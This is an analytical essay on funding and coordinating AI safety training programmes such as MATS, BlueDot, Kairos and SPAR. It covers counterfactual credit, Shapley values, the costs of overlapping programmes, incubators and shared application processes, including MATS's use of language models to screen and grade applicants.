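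BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 alignment course is more informative, because BlueDot knew where people had started. It established from application forms that 18 of the 342 participants were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for everyone online, sent out a survey, and found 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of these, 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot says the course helped them do so sooner or more effectively. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course.

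So BlueDot could reasonably have reported 123 successes, 105, or fewer than 20, depending on the question being asked. A programme that publishes only the first kind of figure looks better than one that publishes the last. BlueDot had no comparison group, so even the lowest figure is an estimate based on its own judgement.

### Why separate claims do not add up

In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), Joey Savoie warned effective altruist organisations about counting the same impact more than once. In his example, someone donates $1,000 after contact with four organisations, each of which spent $500 on winning over such donors. Each organisation reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

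The same thing can happen with careers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people like Lena have a 10% chance of entering AI safety with no programme, 20% with a course, 40% with a fellowship and 60% with both. A hundred of them do both, and 60 enter the field. If each programme counts its alumni working in the field, the two will report 120 placements in total. But 10 of the 60 would have entered anyway, so the programmes together added 50 people.

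A more careful evaluator would estimate each programme's counterfactual impact. Without the course, these people would still have done the fellowship, and 30 would have entered, so the course made a difference of 20. Without the fellowship, 10 would have entered, so the fellowship made a difference of 40. These differences add up to 60, which is still more than the 50 who entered. The simplest explanation is that ten people needed both programmes, so each programme correctly counts them.

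One reply to Savoie objected that neither organisation has made a mistake in a case like this, and that the mistake is to add their answers together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* makes the same argument about four organisations that are all necessary for some benefit. Each organisation's counterfactual impact is the whole benefit, but the four together have produced it only once. Savoie's warning still applies, because donors do compare and add up organisations' claims.

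The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among programmes so that their shares add up to the total. Each programme's share is the average of what it adds when the programmes are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of introduction | Added by course | Added by fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course first | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Fellowship first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
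| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The order is used only for the calculation and doesn't depend on which programme Lena did first. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the method partly because nobody can gain credit by arriving last. He also shows that people who each try to maximise their own counterfactual impact can do worse as a group. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each, for a total of 20. Both donors prefer the joint project because it needs both of them, so each can claim all 15 units.

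Claims can also add up to less than the programmes' combined effect. If people who do both programmes in the example have a 45% chance of entering the field instead of 60%, the course adds five points to the fellowship and the fellowship adds 25 to the course. These claims total 30 points, but the programmes together raised the chance by 35. The total falls short because some people would have entered after either programme alone, so neither can claim them. Sempere's extreme case is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

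A funder looking for duplication should therefore be careful with the phrase "double counting". If the programmes' careful counterfactual claims add up to more than their joint result, the programmes probably help each other, and if the claims add up to less, the programmes probably duplicate some work. Raw placement counts can't distinguish these cases, because both programmes list everyone who attended both.

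### Which number a decision needs

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it can be a poor guide to spending. If the fellowship will run whatever happens, a funder deciding whether to renew the course should value it by the 20 extra entrants it adds. Using its Shapley share of 15 would lead her to undervalue it. If both programmes will close without her grant, she should compare their combined cost with the 50 extra entrants they produce.

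A commenter on Savoie's essay gave an example of how the answers can conflict. Suppose $6 of research and $6 of publicity together raise $10 for charity, but neither raises anything alone. If someone else is certain to pay for the research, a donor can spend $6 on publicity and raise $10. A donor who has to pay for both spends $12 to raise the same $10, losing $2.

Critics of the Shapley value give a similar example. A donor can help fund a project that would save three lives and would almost certainly be funded without her, or she can fund one that would save a single life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation favours the first project because her share of the credit is one and a half lives, even though her money would do far more good in the second.

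Shares also depend on what counts as one organisation. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as a single body. When he splits the government into ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit for the same work falls to about 45,000. By the same logic, the credit due to MATS could change when Kairos took over SPAR, even if participants noticed no difference.

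If three equally good people want one job, training any one of them doesn't affect whether the employer fills it. Sempere gives each of the three about 8% of the credit for the work, and the employer 75%. A fellowship might be entirely responsible for Lena getting a job and still add little to the field, if someone just as good would have taken it. This replaceability matters less where employers leave posts empty because they can't find good candidates.

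Credit also depends on timing. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied to Savoie that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that its advice had brought the change forward by between six months and four years, and that the person would have made it eventually anyway. Counting people in jobs on a single date would miss that benefit if they would all have changed careers by then without the advice, or exaggerate it if they wouldn't have.

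### Data that would settle it

Programmes would first need to know which people they share. With people's consent, they could match their records of applicants, participants and rejections. Kairos is building a shared database that it hopes will eventually help to track impact. Programmes would also need to agree on what counts as an AI safety job, and to record what people were doing and planning before they started, as BlueDot did.

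That would remove duplicate names, but it wouldn't show what Lena would have done without MATS. In an older comment, Kidd described the alternative as junior researchers applying for funding, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. Several similar fellowships now exist, and many applicants MATS rejects could join one instead, so MATS's counterfactual impact may have fallen even if its teaching has improved. Kidd added that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS itself.

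Such a team could start with people who only just missed a place. MATS's mentors wanted 63 more people for summer 2026 than they could initially take. The team could compare what those who never got a place are doing two years later with what the lowest-ranked people who did are doing. MATS also scored applicants to its main research track and advanced roughly the top 600 to the final stage, but that cut-off is less useful because few people just above it are likely to have received an offer. The fairest comparison would come from drawing lots among applicants the mentors couldn't choose between.

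The number of people a trial needs depends on the question. With the invented chances used for Lena, a trial with a few dozen people would detect the effect of a fellowship that raises entry from 20% to 60%. For a course that raises it from 40% to 60%, a trial would need about 95 people with the course and 95 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. Testing whether the course and the fellowship work better together than separately would take about 570 people in each of four groups: neither programme, the course alone, the fellowship alone, and both. That is nearly 2,300 people, about as many as all the fellowships together expect to train in 2026, so leaders will have to rely mostly on interviews with people who have done both.

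## Deciding whether an overlap is wasteful

To decide whether an overlap between two fellowships is wasteful, a funder has to work out what the field would lose if one of them closed. That depends mostly on what is in short supply. Two fellowships in the same city may both be worth funding even if they share half their applicants. But if two fellowships rely on the same ten mentors, the overlap may be wasteful even though they have hardly any applicants in common.

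### Which input is scarce

A fellowship needs applicants, mentors, staff and money. Usually one of these runs out first, and more of the others won't help. A leader can find out which by asking, for each one, whether a little more would let her take another fellow. For example, she could consider $50,000 from a donor, then five hours a week from a good mentor.

| Scarce input | Signs of it | Likely effect of another similar programme |
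|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Places stay empty, or programmes lower their standards to fill them | The programmes divide the same people between them |
| Mentors | Good applicants wait because the mentors who want them are full | Mentors move, and the total number of fellows hardly changes |
| Staff | Jobs running programmes stay open for months | The new programme hires people away from the old ones |
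| Money | Applicants, mentors and staff are ready, but nobody will pay for the places | More people get trained |

Money is probably not the scarcest input in 2026. In *Founding and Field-Building*, MATS says one reason for its new track for founders and field-builders is that funding is growing faster than organisations' ability to use it. A programme may still fail to get a grant because there are few grantmakers. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often have no time to look into promising proposals. A leader whose application goes unanswered may therefore be short of a grantmaker's attention, and a smaller budget won't fix that.

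It is also best to compare programmes by how much of the scarce input they use. If donors have money to spare but mentors have no free time, a fellowship that costs twice as much per fellow but uses half as much mentor time may be the better one.

### Why free entry can produce too many

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows when new competitors are bad for a market, although economists usually expect them to be good for it. In the paper's model, firms that choose to enter a market pay a fixed set-up cost and then compete for customers. Too many firms enter if each newcomer causes the others to sell less and if firms charge more than it costs them to make one more unit.

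Suppose a new bakery pays $20,000 a year for its rent and oven. It sells 12,000 loaves at $2 more than the ingredients cost, so it makes a profit of $4,000. But 9,000 of those loaves replace ones that other bakeries would have sold at the same price, so the others lose $18,000. Opening was a sensible decision for the new baker, but it leaves the town $14,000 worse off because he pays for a second oven mainly to bake bread that people were already buying.

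A market can have far more firms than would be best and still lose only a small share of its value. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, where firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce, the best number of firms *N*\* and the number *N* that enter satisfy (*N* + 1)² = (*N*\* + 1)³. If three firms would be best, seven enter, and the market loses 7.8% of the value it could have produced. If eight would be best, 26 enter, but the loss is only 3.8%, because set-up costs in that market are lower. So a funder who counts 20 fellowships where she thinks eight would be enough hasn't yet shown that much money is being wasted.

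Another of their examples is closer to a field with a fixed number of mentors. If firms form a cartel that keeps total output the same however many firms there are, one firm is enough. Others still enter for a share of the profits, until set-up costs have used them up. Similarly, if there are only enough mentors for 100 fellows, a fourth fellowship will need its own director, office and admissions round, but the field will still train 100 people.

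The problem could be worse or better among charities than among bakeries. It could be worse because falling sales can't close a free programme as they can a bakery. If donors reward every placement a programme can list, its founder has the same incentive to enter as the baker. But unlike bakers, most founders also want the rest of the field to do well, and one who learned that she would mainly take fellows from other programmes might drop the idea.

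There may also be too few programmes. The main beneficiaries of AI safety work will never attend a fellowship or donate to one, so a useful programme may go unfunded. Mankiw and Whinston compare free entry with the choices of a planner who sets the number of firms but can't control how they behave. Ordinary markets have no such planner, but Coefficient Giving, which according to Zurek probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, comes close to being one.

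Radio is a useful comparison because listeners don't pay either. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 American cities to estimate how total listening and advertising revenue change with the number of stations. A similar study of field-building would test whether more people enter AI safety when there are more programmes. This would be much harder because there is only one AI safety field, and almost everything in it has grown at once.

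### What a displaced place costs

A funder can do a rougher calculation for a single programme. To use invented figures, a new fellowship might have fixed costs of $600,000 and spend another $30,000 on each fellow. With 30 fellows, it would cost $1.5 million, or $50,000 per fellow. The $30,000 is plausible, since MATS's stipend and computing budget came to about that much per fellow for the ten weeks of its autumn 2026 round, excluding housing, meals and travel.

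If half of the 30 places displace places at other programmes, the field gains only 15 fellows for $1.5 million, or $100,000 per additional fellow.

The other programmes may save some money when they take fewer people. If they save $30,000 on each place they lose, and their funders can spend it elsewhere, the net cost is lower:

| Places displaced | Additional fellows | Cost of each, if other programmes save nothing | Cost of each, if they save $30,000 a place |
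|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 20 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| 15 | 15 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| 20 | 10 | $150,000 | $90,000 |

Savings don't remove the problem, because the new programme's fixed costs are still spread over fewer additional people. If all 30 places displaced others, the field would have spent $600,000 on a second set of managers and offices without adding anyone.

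These figures should be compared with the cost of expanding an existing fellowship. If one has spare desks and could find 15 more mentors, it might take 15 more fellows for $30,000 each, or $450,000 in total. The new fellowship would then have to offer something the existing one couldn't. But if the existing one is full and would have to rent another building and hire another team, expanding it might cost as much as starting a new one.

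### When other people fill the vacated places

A new programme can displace fewer places than it appears to. If Lena, the computer science student, turns down an offer from MATS for a new fellowship, MATS can offer her place to someone on its waiting list, which included 63 people its mentors wanted for summer 2026. That person may give up a place at Pivotal, which can then invite someone else. The chain ends with a person who would otherwise have had no fellowship, so the field gains a fellow even though the new programme took Lena from MATS.

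A funder should judge the new place by the last person in this chain. Lena would have been trained anyway, so crediting the new fellowship with her training would exaggerate its effect. The last person may be almost as promising as Lena if programmes reject many people who are nearly as good as those they accept. Otherwise, the extra place may be worth little.

Chains also take time. If Lena withdraws two months before MATS starts, someone else has time to arrange leave from work and find a flat. If she withdraws three days before, her place will probably stay empty. Withdrawals left ARENA's summer round with empty places, even though it had hundreds of other applicants.

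If a researcher who has time for two fellows supervises them at a new programme instead of an existing one, the existing programme loses two places, and applicants on its waiting list can't replace the mentor. The field gains only if the new programme finds researchers who wouldn't have mentored otherwise, persuades existing mentors to give more time, or provides research managers so that each mentor can take more fellows.

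A leader can estimate the displacement by asking each of her mentors whether, without her programme, they would have supervised someone elsewhere that season. In the invented example, if the mentors of 15 of the 30 fellows say yes, her cost per additional fellow is closer to $100,000 than to $50,000. She should ask before she recruits them, while her plans are still easy to change. She can ask prospective staff a similar question, because a programme manager who leaves ARENA to run a rival bootcamp hasn't increased the number of people who can run bootcamps.

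### Second chances

Overlap can also be useful, because selection committees make mistakes and a person whom one programme wrongly rejects can try another. Zurek notes that even programmes as similar as MATS and Astra may have different admission criteria, so someone who suits one may not suit the other.

Suppose Lena would make a good researcher and has a 30% chance of getting into each of three fellowships. If they decide independently, the chance that all three reject her is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so she has a 66% chance of at least one offer. If the three make one shared decision, her chance is 30%.

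If three fellowships have 30 places each, they can train 90 people whether or not they decide separately. Someone with three offers can accept only one, and the other two places go to other applicants. Separate decisions make it less likely that one reviewer's mistake will keep Lena out of the field, but she takes a place that someone else would have had, so the field benefits only if she is better than the person she replaces.

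Weaker applicants get more chances too. Someone with a 10% chance at each of the three fellowships has a 27% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. Real decisions are never fully independent, because reviewers see the same degrees, publications and references. If all three fellowships undervalue people without a famous university on their CV, applying to all three will help those people much less than the calculation implies. The case for keeping two programmes separate is therefore weaker when they admit people in the same way.

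### Different bets on research

Programmes also differ in the research they support. Mankiw and Whinston found that a market can end up with too few firms, rather than too many, when customers value variety, because a new firm adds a choice but can't charge for its full value. A fellowship whose mentors think most current research is mistaken may be valuable in this way, even if it competes for the same students.

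Philosophers of science have studied how much of this variety a field should have. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to discover the structure of a molecule. They all agree that the first is more likely to work, so they all use it, and if it fails, nobody has tried the other.

In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

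Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. If all 20 use the better method, they have a 49% chance of success. If 11 use it and 9 use the other, the chance is 70%. Splitting up helps because the first few chemists on the other method add a lot to the chance of success, while the twentieth on the better method adds almost nothing.

Dividing people between methods isn't always right. With only two chemists, both should use the better method. In general, a field of *N* people should split when ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This is more likely when the field has many people, when each method soon has as many as it can use, or when the methods are about equally promising. In another version of the model, a method achieves little until enough people are working on it, so splitting a small group can leave both methods with too few.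 Six mentors who disagree about research might do better to run one good fellowship than two that are too small to be useful.

Kitcher also argued that selfish scientists may divide themselves between methods better than selfless ones. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, a scientist has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer rivals. In the example with 20 chemists, nobody would gain by switching once 14 were using the better method and six the other. The group would then have a 68% chance of success, close to the best it could do.

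In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used the same kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule works well when later successes add little, as with the structure of a molecule, which only needs to be discovered once. But if two fellowships each produce a good researcher and both researchers find useful work, the second is worth about as much as the first, so a funder who gave all her money to the most successful fellowship would be misapplying the rule.

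Field-builders have no automatic incentive to take on neglected work. If donors mainly reward the number of people who get jobs at well-known organisations, the safest plan for a new fellowship is to copy an existing one. Funders who want a variety of programmes have to fund that variety deliberately.

These models are a poor basis for calculating how many fellowships there should be. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) points out that they require every scientist to know what all the others are doing. Weisberg's research page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, adds that he and Ryan Muldoon found quite different behaviour when they slightly weakened two of the main assumptions. The models do show that funding only the most promising approach can be a mistake, even when everyone agrees which one it is.

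### Access, experiments and insurance

A second programme may reach people who couldn't attend the first. A bootcamp in Nairobi could teach exactly what ARENA teaches in London and draw almost no participants away from it, because many of the people attending in Nairobi couldn't get a visa or leave their families for a month. This argument is weaker for ARBOx, because Oxford is close to London.

Programmes can also learn from each other's experiments, as long as they try different things and compare results. If one bootcamp replaces lectures with projects and another keeps the lectures, their leaders may find out which works better. If both use the same syllabus, the second provides more places but little new information.

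It may be better to let such experiments run for a while before everyone adopts the apparent winner. Weisberg describes computer simulations by Kevin Zollman in which scientists test two hypotheses and share their results. Groups where each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the truth more often than groups where everyone heard from everyone. But when fully connected groups of ten did find the truth, they were about five times faster. By analogy, if programmes all copy the first promising result, they may be copying a fluke, but they will take longer to improve if they ignore each other. Bootcamp organisers are very different from simulated scientists, so this is only a reason for caution.

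Finally, a second programme can keep a stage of the pipeline open if the first one closes. Suppose each of two fellowships has a 10% chance of closing in a given year for its own reasons, such as the departure of its director. The chance that both close is 1%. But if they share a funder, and there is a 5% chance that the funder stops paying for fellowships, the chance that both close rises to about 6%. A second fellowship therefore provides much less insurance if it has the same donor, building and mentors as the first.

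For each of these benefits, a funder should ask whether an existing programme could provide it more cheaply. ARENA could try a new way of teaching with half of one cohort, and MATS could ask a second reviewer to look at the applicants it nearly accepted, but neither could easily protect the field against its own closure.

### The generalist programmes of 2026

In April 2026 Kairos argued that the biggest shortage in AI safety was now of generalists rather than researchers. Within a few months, several organisations started programmes for them. Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency, MATS added its Founding and Field-Building track, and others piloted Gen Stream. Astra already had a field-building track.

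A market with free entry can become crowded even when each entrant's plan makes sense alone. Suppose the field needs 100 more generalists a year, and five organisations read the same report and each plan to train 60. Together they would train 300, and nobody would notice the surplus until the first participants started looking for jobs, by which time the second round might already have opened.

In 2026 the programmes were probably still a long way from that. Research fellowships were expected to train roughly seven or eight times as many people as all other fellowships, so there were few generalist places to displace. Employers also seem to have had trouble filling these jobs, though much of the evidence is informal. MATS could add a track for less than the cost of a new organisation because it already had offices, housing and an admissions team. Mankiw and Whinston found that the loss from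 excess entry disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided competition brings prices close to costs. Charities set no prices, but the point about set-up costs still applies, because a cheap duplicate wastes little money.

Mentors' time is the more likely problem. Fellows on MATS's track get weekly guidance from people who have founded or run organisations. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists mentors for winter 2027 from BlueDot Impact, the forecasting platform Metaculus and Eleos, which studies the welfare of AI systems. The shortage has made these people's time among the most valuable. If 20 fellows each get an hour a week for 12 weeks, their mentors will spend 240 hours, or about six working weeks. That may be an excellent use of their time if several fellows go on to run programmes, but it would be a poor one if most return to research.

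The programmes also need generalists to run them. Kairos had three staff in January and 12 by September, and wants 18 by the end of the year. Not all of these jobs are for generalists, and Kairos runs much more than the Generator Residency. But if a field is short of programme managers, it should count how many of them are working on training new ones.

On balance, the overlap was worth allowing in 2026, because there was probably a shortage and the programmes could show which kind of training works. Whether to add another programme depends on what happens to the first participants. If most of them are in jobs that had been hard to fill, there is room for more. If they are moving from one generalist programme to the next, the shortage was probably of experience that a three-month fellowship can't provide.

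### Kairos Labs and the existing incubators

An incubator helps people start organisations, usually with advice, contacts and money. Kairos plans to open one, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Kairos acknowledges that Catalyze, BlueDot, Halcyon and others already run incubators, but says they leave a large gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well and care about its aims. Zurek also lists Seldon Lab and an incubator at Constellation, so Kairos Labs would be at least the sixth.

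The overlap is harder to justify here than among generalist programmes, because nobody has good evidence about what is scarce. Zurek found no solid data showing that AI safety has too few founders, and no incubator that had publicly reported a shortage. She guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most and that fewer survive. She also thinks there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

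If founders are scarce, a sixth incubator could mostly compete for people whom the other five would have helped. Suppose Kairos Labs spent $1 million on ten projects, eight of which would have started without it. Each of the two additional projects would have cost $500,000, rather than the $100,000 average across all ten. The other eight might still do better with Kairos's help, but Kairos would need separate evidence of that.

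Kairos believes it can increase the number of founders. It says the field lacks people who can carry out new projects, but that many more would try if starting a charity were much easier. This is plausible, because someone with a good plan for a conference may not want to spend months registering a charity, opening a bank account and finding an accountant. An incubator that did all this could turn an employee into a founder. The disagreement is therefore about whether Kairos Labs would create founders or attract people who were already going to start something.

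Zurek partly supports Kairos's claim that there is a gap. Incubators usually want founders to show they are credible, and people in AI safety mostly gain credibility through research fellowships, which select for research skills. A talented organiser could therefore be rejected by all five. But MATS's new track is for people starting organisations and programmes, including non-technical ones, so the gap may have narrowed by the time Kairos Labs opens.

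Kairos could test its claim cheaply before hiring a full team. It could ask the existing incubators how many non-technical teams they rejected last year, and how many of those they would have accepted with more money or different advisers. It could also ask its own applicants where else they had applied and what they would do if Kairos turned them down. If most had offers elsewhere, Kairos could pay another incubator to add a non-technical stream. If most had kept their jobs because no incubator would take them, a sixth incubator would be worth its fixed costs.

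## Sharing application forms, tests and deadlines

Two fellowships that assess the same applicants separately can waste people's time, even if both are worth funding. Their leaders could agree on dates, accept each other's references and test scores, use a single form, or choose participants together. The options later in this list take more work and leave each programme with less control, so leaders should first check which parts of the process take up applicants' time.

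### How one applicant spent 60 hours

In 2025 yeedrag, the applicant who got into SPAR but not MATS, applied to seven programmes and published the hours that each one took.

| Programme | General form | Project or mentor questions | Coding test | Work tests | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 8, including project questions | — | — | — | 1 | 9 |
| MATS | 4 | 13 | 2 | 3 | — | 22 |
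| CHAI internship | 1 | — | 2 | — | — | 3 |
| MARS | 1 | 2 | — | — | — | 3 |
| Astra | 3 | — | Reused from MATS | 12 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| ERA | 2 | — | — | — | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| LASR Labs | 2 | — | 2 | — | — | 4 |
| All seven | 21 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 60 |

CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and MARS is a mostly online mentoring programme that starts with two weeks in Cambridge. The log's total for MARS is four hours, but the two stages listed add up to three.

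Half of the 60 hours went on questions about particular projects or mentors and on work tests, in which applicants do a sample of research. The general forms outside SPAR took 13 hours.

Other applicants have spent longer on a single programme. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports 35 to 40 hours on a successful application for autumn 2026. The general form took two hours, and 20 to 25 hours went on questions from MATS's streams, which are mentors or groups of mentors with a shared research agenda. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an application in an earlier round that took 31 tracked hours and included nine interviews in one week. All three applicants got well beyond the first stage, so most people probably spend much less.

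### Agreeing on dates

Setting the same application deadline is easy but often unhelpful. In 2026, applications for both Pivotal's fellowship and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* closed on 3 May. Pivotal's fellowship ended in August and Astra's began in September, so someone could have done both, but would have had to finish the applications at the same time. Deadlines a few weeks apart would have suited such applicants better.

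It is more useful to agree on when applicants must reply to offers. The successful MATS applicant had a few days to accept, and had to cancel housing in Pittsburgh and drop out of a master's programme. Someone still waiting to hear from another fellowship would have had to accept or decline without knowing whether they would get the other place. With a common reply date, programmes could make offers at any time but could not require an answer before that date.

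The disadvantage is that programmes would find out later which places were free, so they would need to set the date early enough for people on waiting lists to arrange leave and housing. Some programmes already have similar calendars. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* scheduled acceptances for its January 2026 round for 6 November, and MATS plans to send offers for January 2027 in the first half of November. Programmes with dates like these could agree on a reply date without changing much else. Programmes that run in different seasons have less reason to join, because an applicant can accept places on both.

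### Reusing references and test scores

Astra let applicants reuse the coding score and two references from their MATS application, according to yeedrag, who avoided a second two-hour test. Reusing references also saves time for referees, some of whom are busy researchers that programmes want as mentors. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter, but if five programmes each send a different form, a referee still has to fill in all five.

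The arrangement may have changed since then. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications to the round that began in September 2026, lists a coding test and a reference check but doesn't mention MATS.

Programmes can share a test only if they want to measure the same thing. MATS's test that year rewarded code that was easy to change later, while CHAI applicants had to implement one of three algorithms. LASR Labs used multiple-choice questions on the basics of machine learning as well as coding problems. One applicant, yeedrag, got full marks at MATS and CHAI but guessed many of the multiple-choice answers at LASR Labs. Someone with full marks from MATS might therefore lack knowledge that LASR Labs considers essential.

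Even when two programmes want the same test, the score may not predict much. The best evidence is the May 2026 analysis of MATS data that also covered the alumni survey. It has no named author or publisher, and no MATS page appears to link to it. But MATS or a collaborator almost certainly produced it, because it uses detailed records of applicants and mentors' ratings, and its numbers of fellows and mentors match those MATS advertised. A reference to an AI assistant's instruction file suggests that AI helped to write it. Where its text and tables disagree, the tables are probably more reliable.

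One part of it, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, covers three rounds in which MATS used the same coding test. A randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the people MATS admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

The test may still have kept out people who couldn't code well enough. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, who tended to have higher scores, so nobody knows how the others would have done. Each correlation also comes from about 60 or 70 people and could be wrong by roughly 0.25 in either direction. The figures are a reason not to give much weight to small differences in score, but they don't show that coding tests are useless.

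Sharing a score becomes risky when every programme uses it to reject people. One applicant who joined MATS in autumn 2026 had scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently among the lowest scores. If several fellowships had agreed to reject anyone below 500, they would all have rejected this person over one test result. It is safer to let applicants choose whether to send an old score or take a new test, and to let each programme decide how much the score counts.

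### One form for several programmes

Kairos has suggested a unified application system for the field. Based on yeedrag's log, replacing all six general forms outside SPAR with MATS's four-hour form would have saved nine hours, or 15% of the total. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because some programmes would have added their own questions. yeedrag was already copying answers from the MATS form into the others.

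Shorter forms could have saved almost as much. If each of the six had taken an hour, as the CHAI and MARS forms did, yeedrag would have saved seven hours without any agreement between programmes. Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026, so that most people would need less than an hour for the main part and 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

Pivotal made the change partly because of a calculator it had published for people deciding whether to apply. The calculator multiplies an applicant's chance of getting in by how much more the fellowship is worth to her than her alternative, adds £10 for what she learns by applying, and subtracts the value of her time. In one of its examples, a professional who values her time at £60 an hour has a 10% chance of a fellowship worth £1,500 more to her than her current job. Her chance is worth £150, so a three-hour application would leave her £20 worse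 off, and a two-hour one £40 better off. Long forms are therefore most likely to put off people with good jobs, including the experienced people the field is short of.

The main danger of a common form is that it makes extra applications almost free. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three of eight fellowships, spend two hours on each form, and compete for 240 places in total. With a common form, each spends two hours once but applies to six fellowships:

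| Invented example | Separate forms | Common form |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' hours | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Applications per place | 12.5 | 25 |
| Reviewers' hours, at 15 minutes each | 750 | 1,500 |

Applicants save far more time than reviewers lose. But the reviewers are staff, whose time may be scarcer, and they would probably spend less of it on each application or rely more on automatic filters. They would also find it harder to tell which applicants really wanted to come, because applying to one more programme would take only a click.

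The extra applications would be unevenly distributed. On SPAR's shared platform, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR now puts a badge on projects with fewer applications, though it warns that the badge can attract enough people to fill those projects quickly. A common form could also show applicants which fellowships have fewer applications.

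American universities have a version of this system, the Common Application, which lets students send one form to many colleges. Colleges can add their own essay questions, so each extra application still takes some work, and many colleges charge a fee. Fellowships are free to apply to, so they would need another way to limit applications, such as letting each person choose at most four programmes.

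MATS does not limit how many streams an applicant can choose. The successful autumn applicant applied to nine, wrote about 4,500 words for them, heard back from only one, and now recommends applying to three to five. A limit would have saved the applicant some time and left reviewers with fewer half-hearted answers to read.

A common form would remove some useful questions. ERA gave applicants 30 seconds to think about a prompt and five minutes to record an answer, then interviewed the best for an hour on abstract questions about AI risk. yeedrag thought this was the best process of the seven, and it took only three and a half hours. If a common form replaced ERA's first stage with essays, ERA might choose people who write better but think less well. Programmes could avoid this by sharing only basic facts, such as education, work history and dates available.

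### When MATS centralised its admissions

MATS has already tried joint selection among its own streams. Each stream used to review its own applicants, much as separate fellowships do, and MATS told applicants for winter 2026 that the process was not standardised between streams. Over four rounds, the number of applicants grew from 878 to about 2,200, according to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. MATS added some central review in the third of these rounds, and in summer 2026 it put all applicants through central review first.

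The MATS application process had three stages. In the first, a language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants. In the second, MATS used a language model to grade the remaining applicants' materials. For the empirical track, it combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4, with research skills counting for 50%, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. In the third, 804 people applied to streams, and 519 of them were either ranked by a stream or invited to a further step.

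Asking streams' questions later in the application, instead of at the start, probably saved applicants the most time. In summer 2026, the 1,399 people who left before the third stage never had to answer them. If each would have spent five hours on the questions (an invented figure, well below yeedrag's 13), the change saved about 7,000 hours. A fellowship can make the same change without a partner.

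The score was moderately good at predicting whom the streams would choose. According to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, when an empirical applicant whom a stream ranked was paired with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. This exaggerates the score's value, because most low scorers never reached the streams. Among applicants who did, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

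*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a stricter cut-off that would remove the lowest 30% to 40% of those who reach the streams. Its table shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, although the text says that streams almost never want these people. Removing the lowest 30% would have excluded about 32 of the 130 people whom streams ranked. Some of them had probably reached the streams by special routes, without which MATS would have lost people its mentors wanted. For example, streams ranked eight of 14 people who had failed the second stage but trained with the researcher Neel Nanda, who runs a separate selection process.

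It is harder to say whether central review finds better fellows. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three earlier rounds. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 fellows and would probably be lower for new applicants. Other programmes have also struggled to predict how applicants will do. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that none of their measures of applicants to combined medical and research degrees predicted performance on the course. Yale EA, a student group, found no evidence after two years that its interview scores predicted who would become engaged.

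*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average rating of fellows rose from 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 when MATS added some central review. The share of fellows rated at least 8 rose from 25% to 40%. These increases could reflect a real improvement or a change in how MATS recorded overall ratings. Mentors had not yet rated anyone from the fully central round when the analysis came out.

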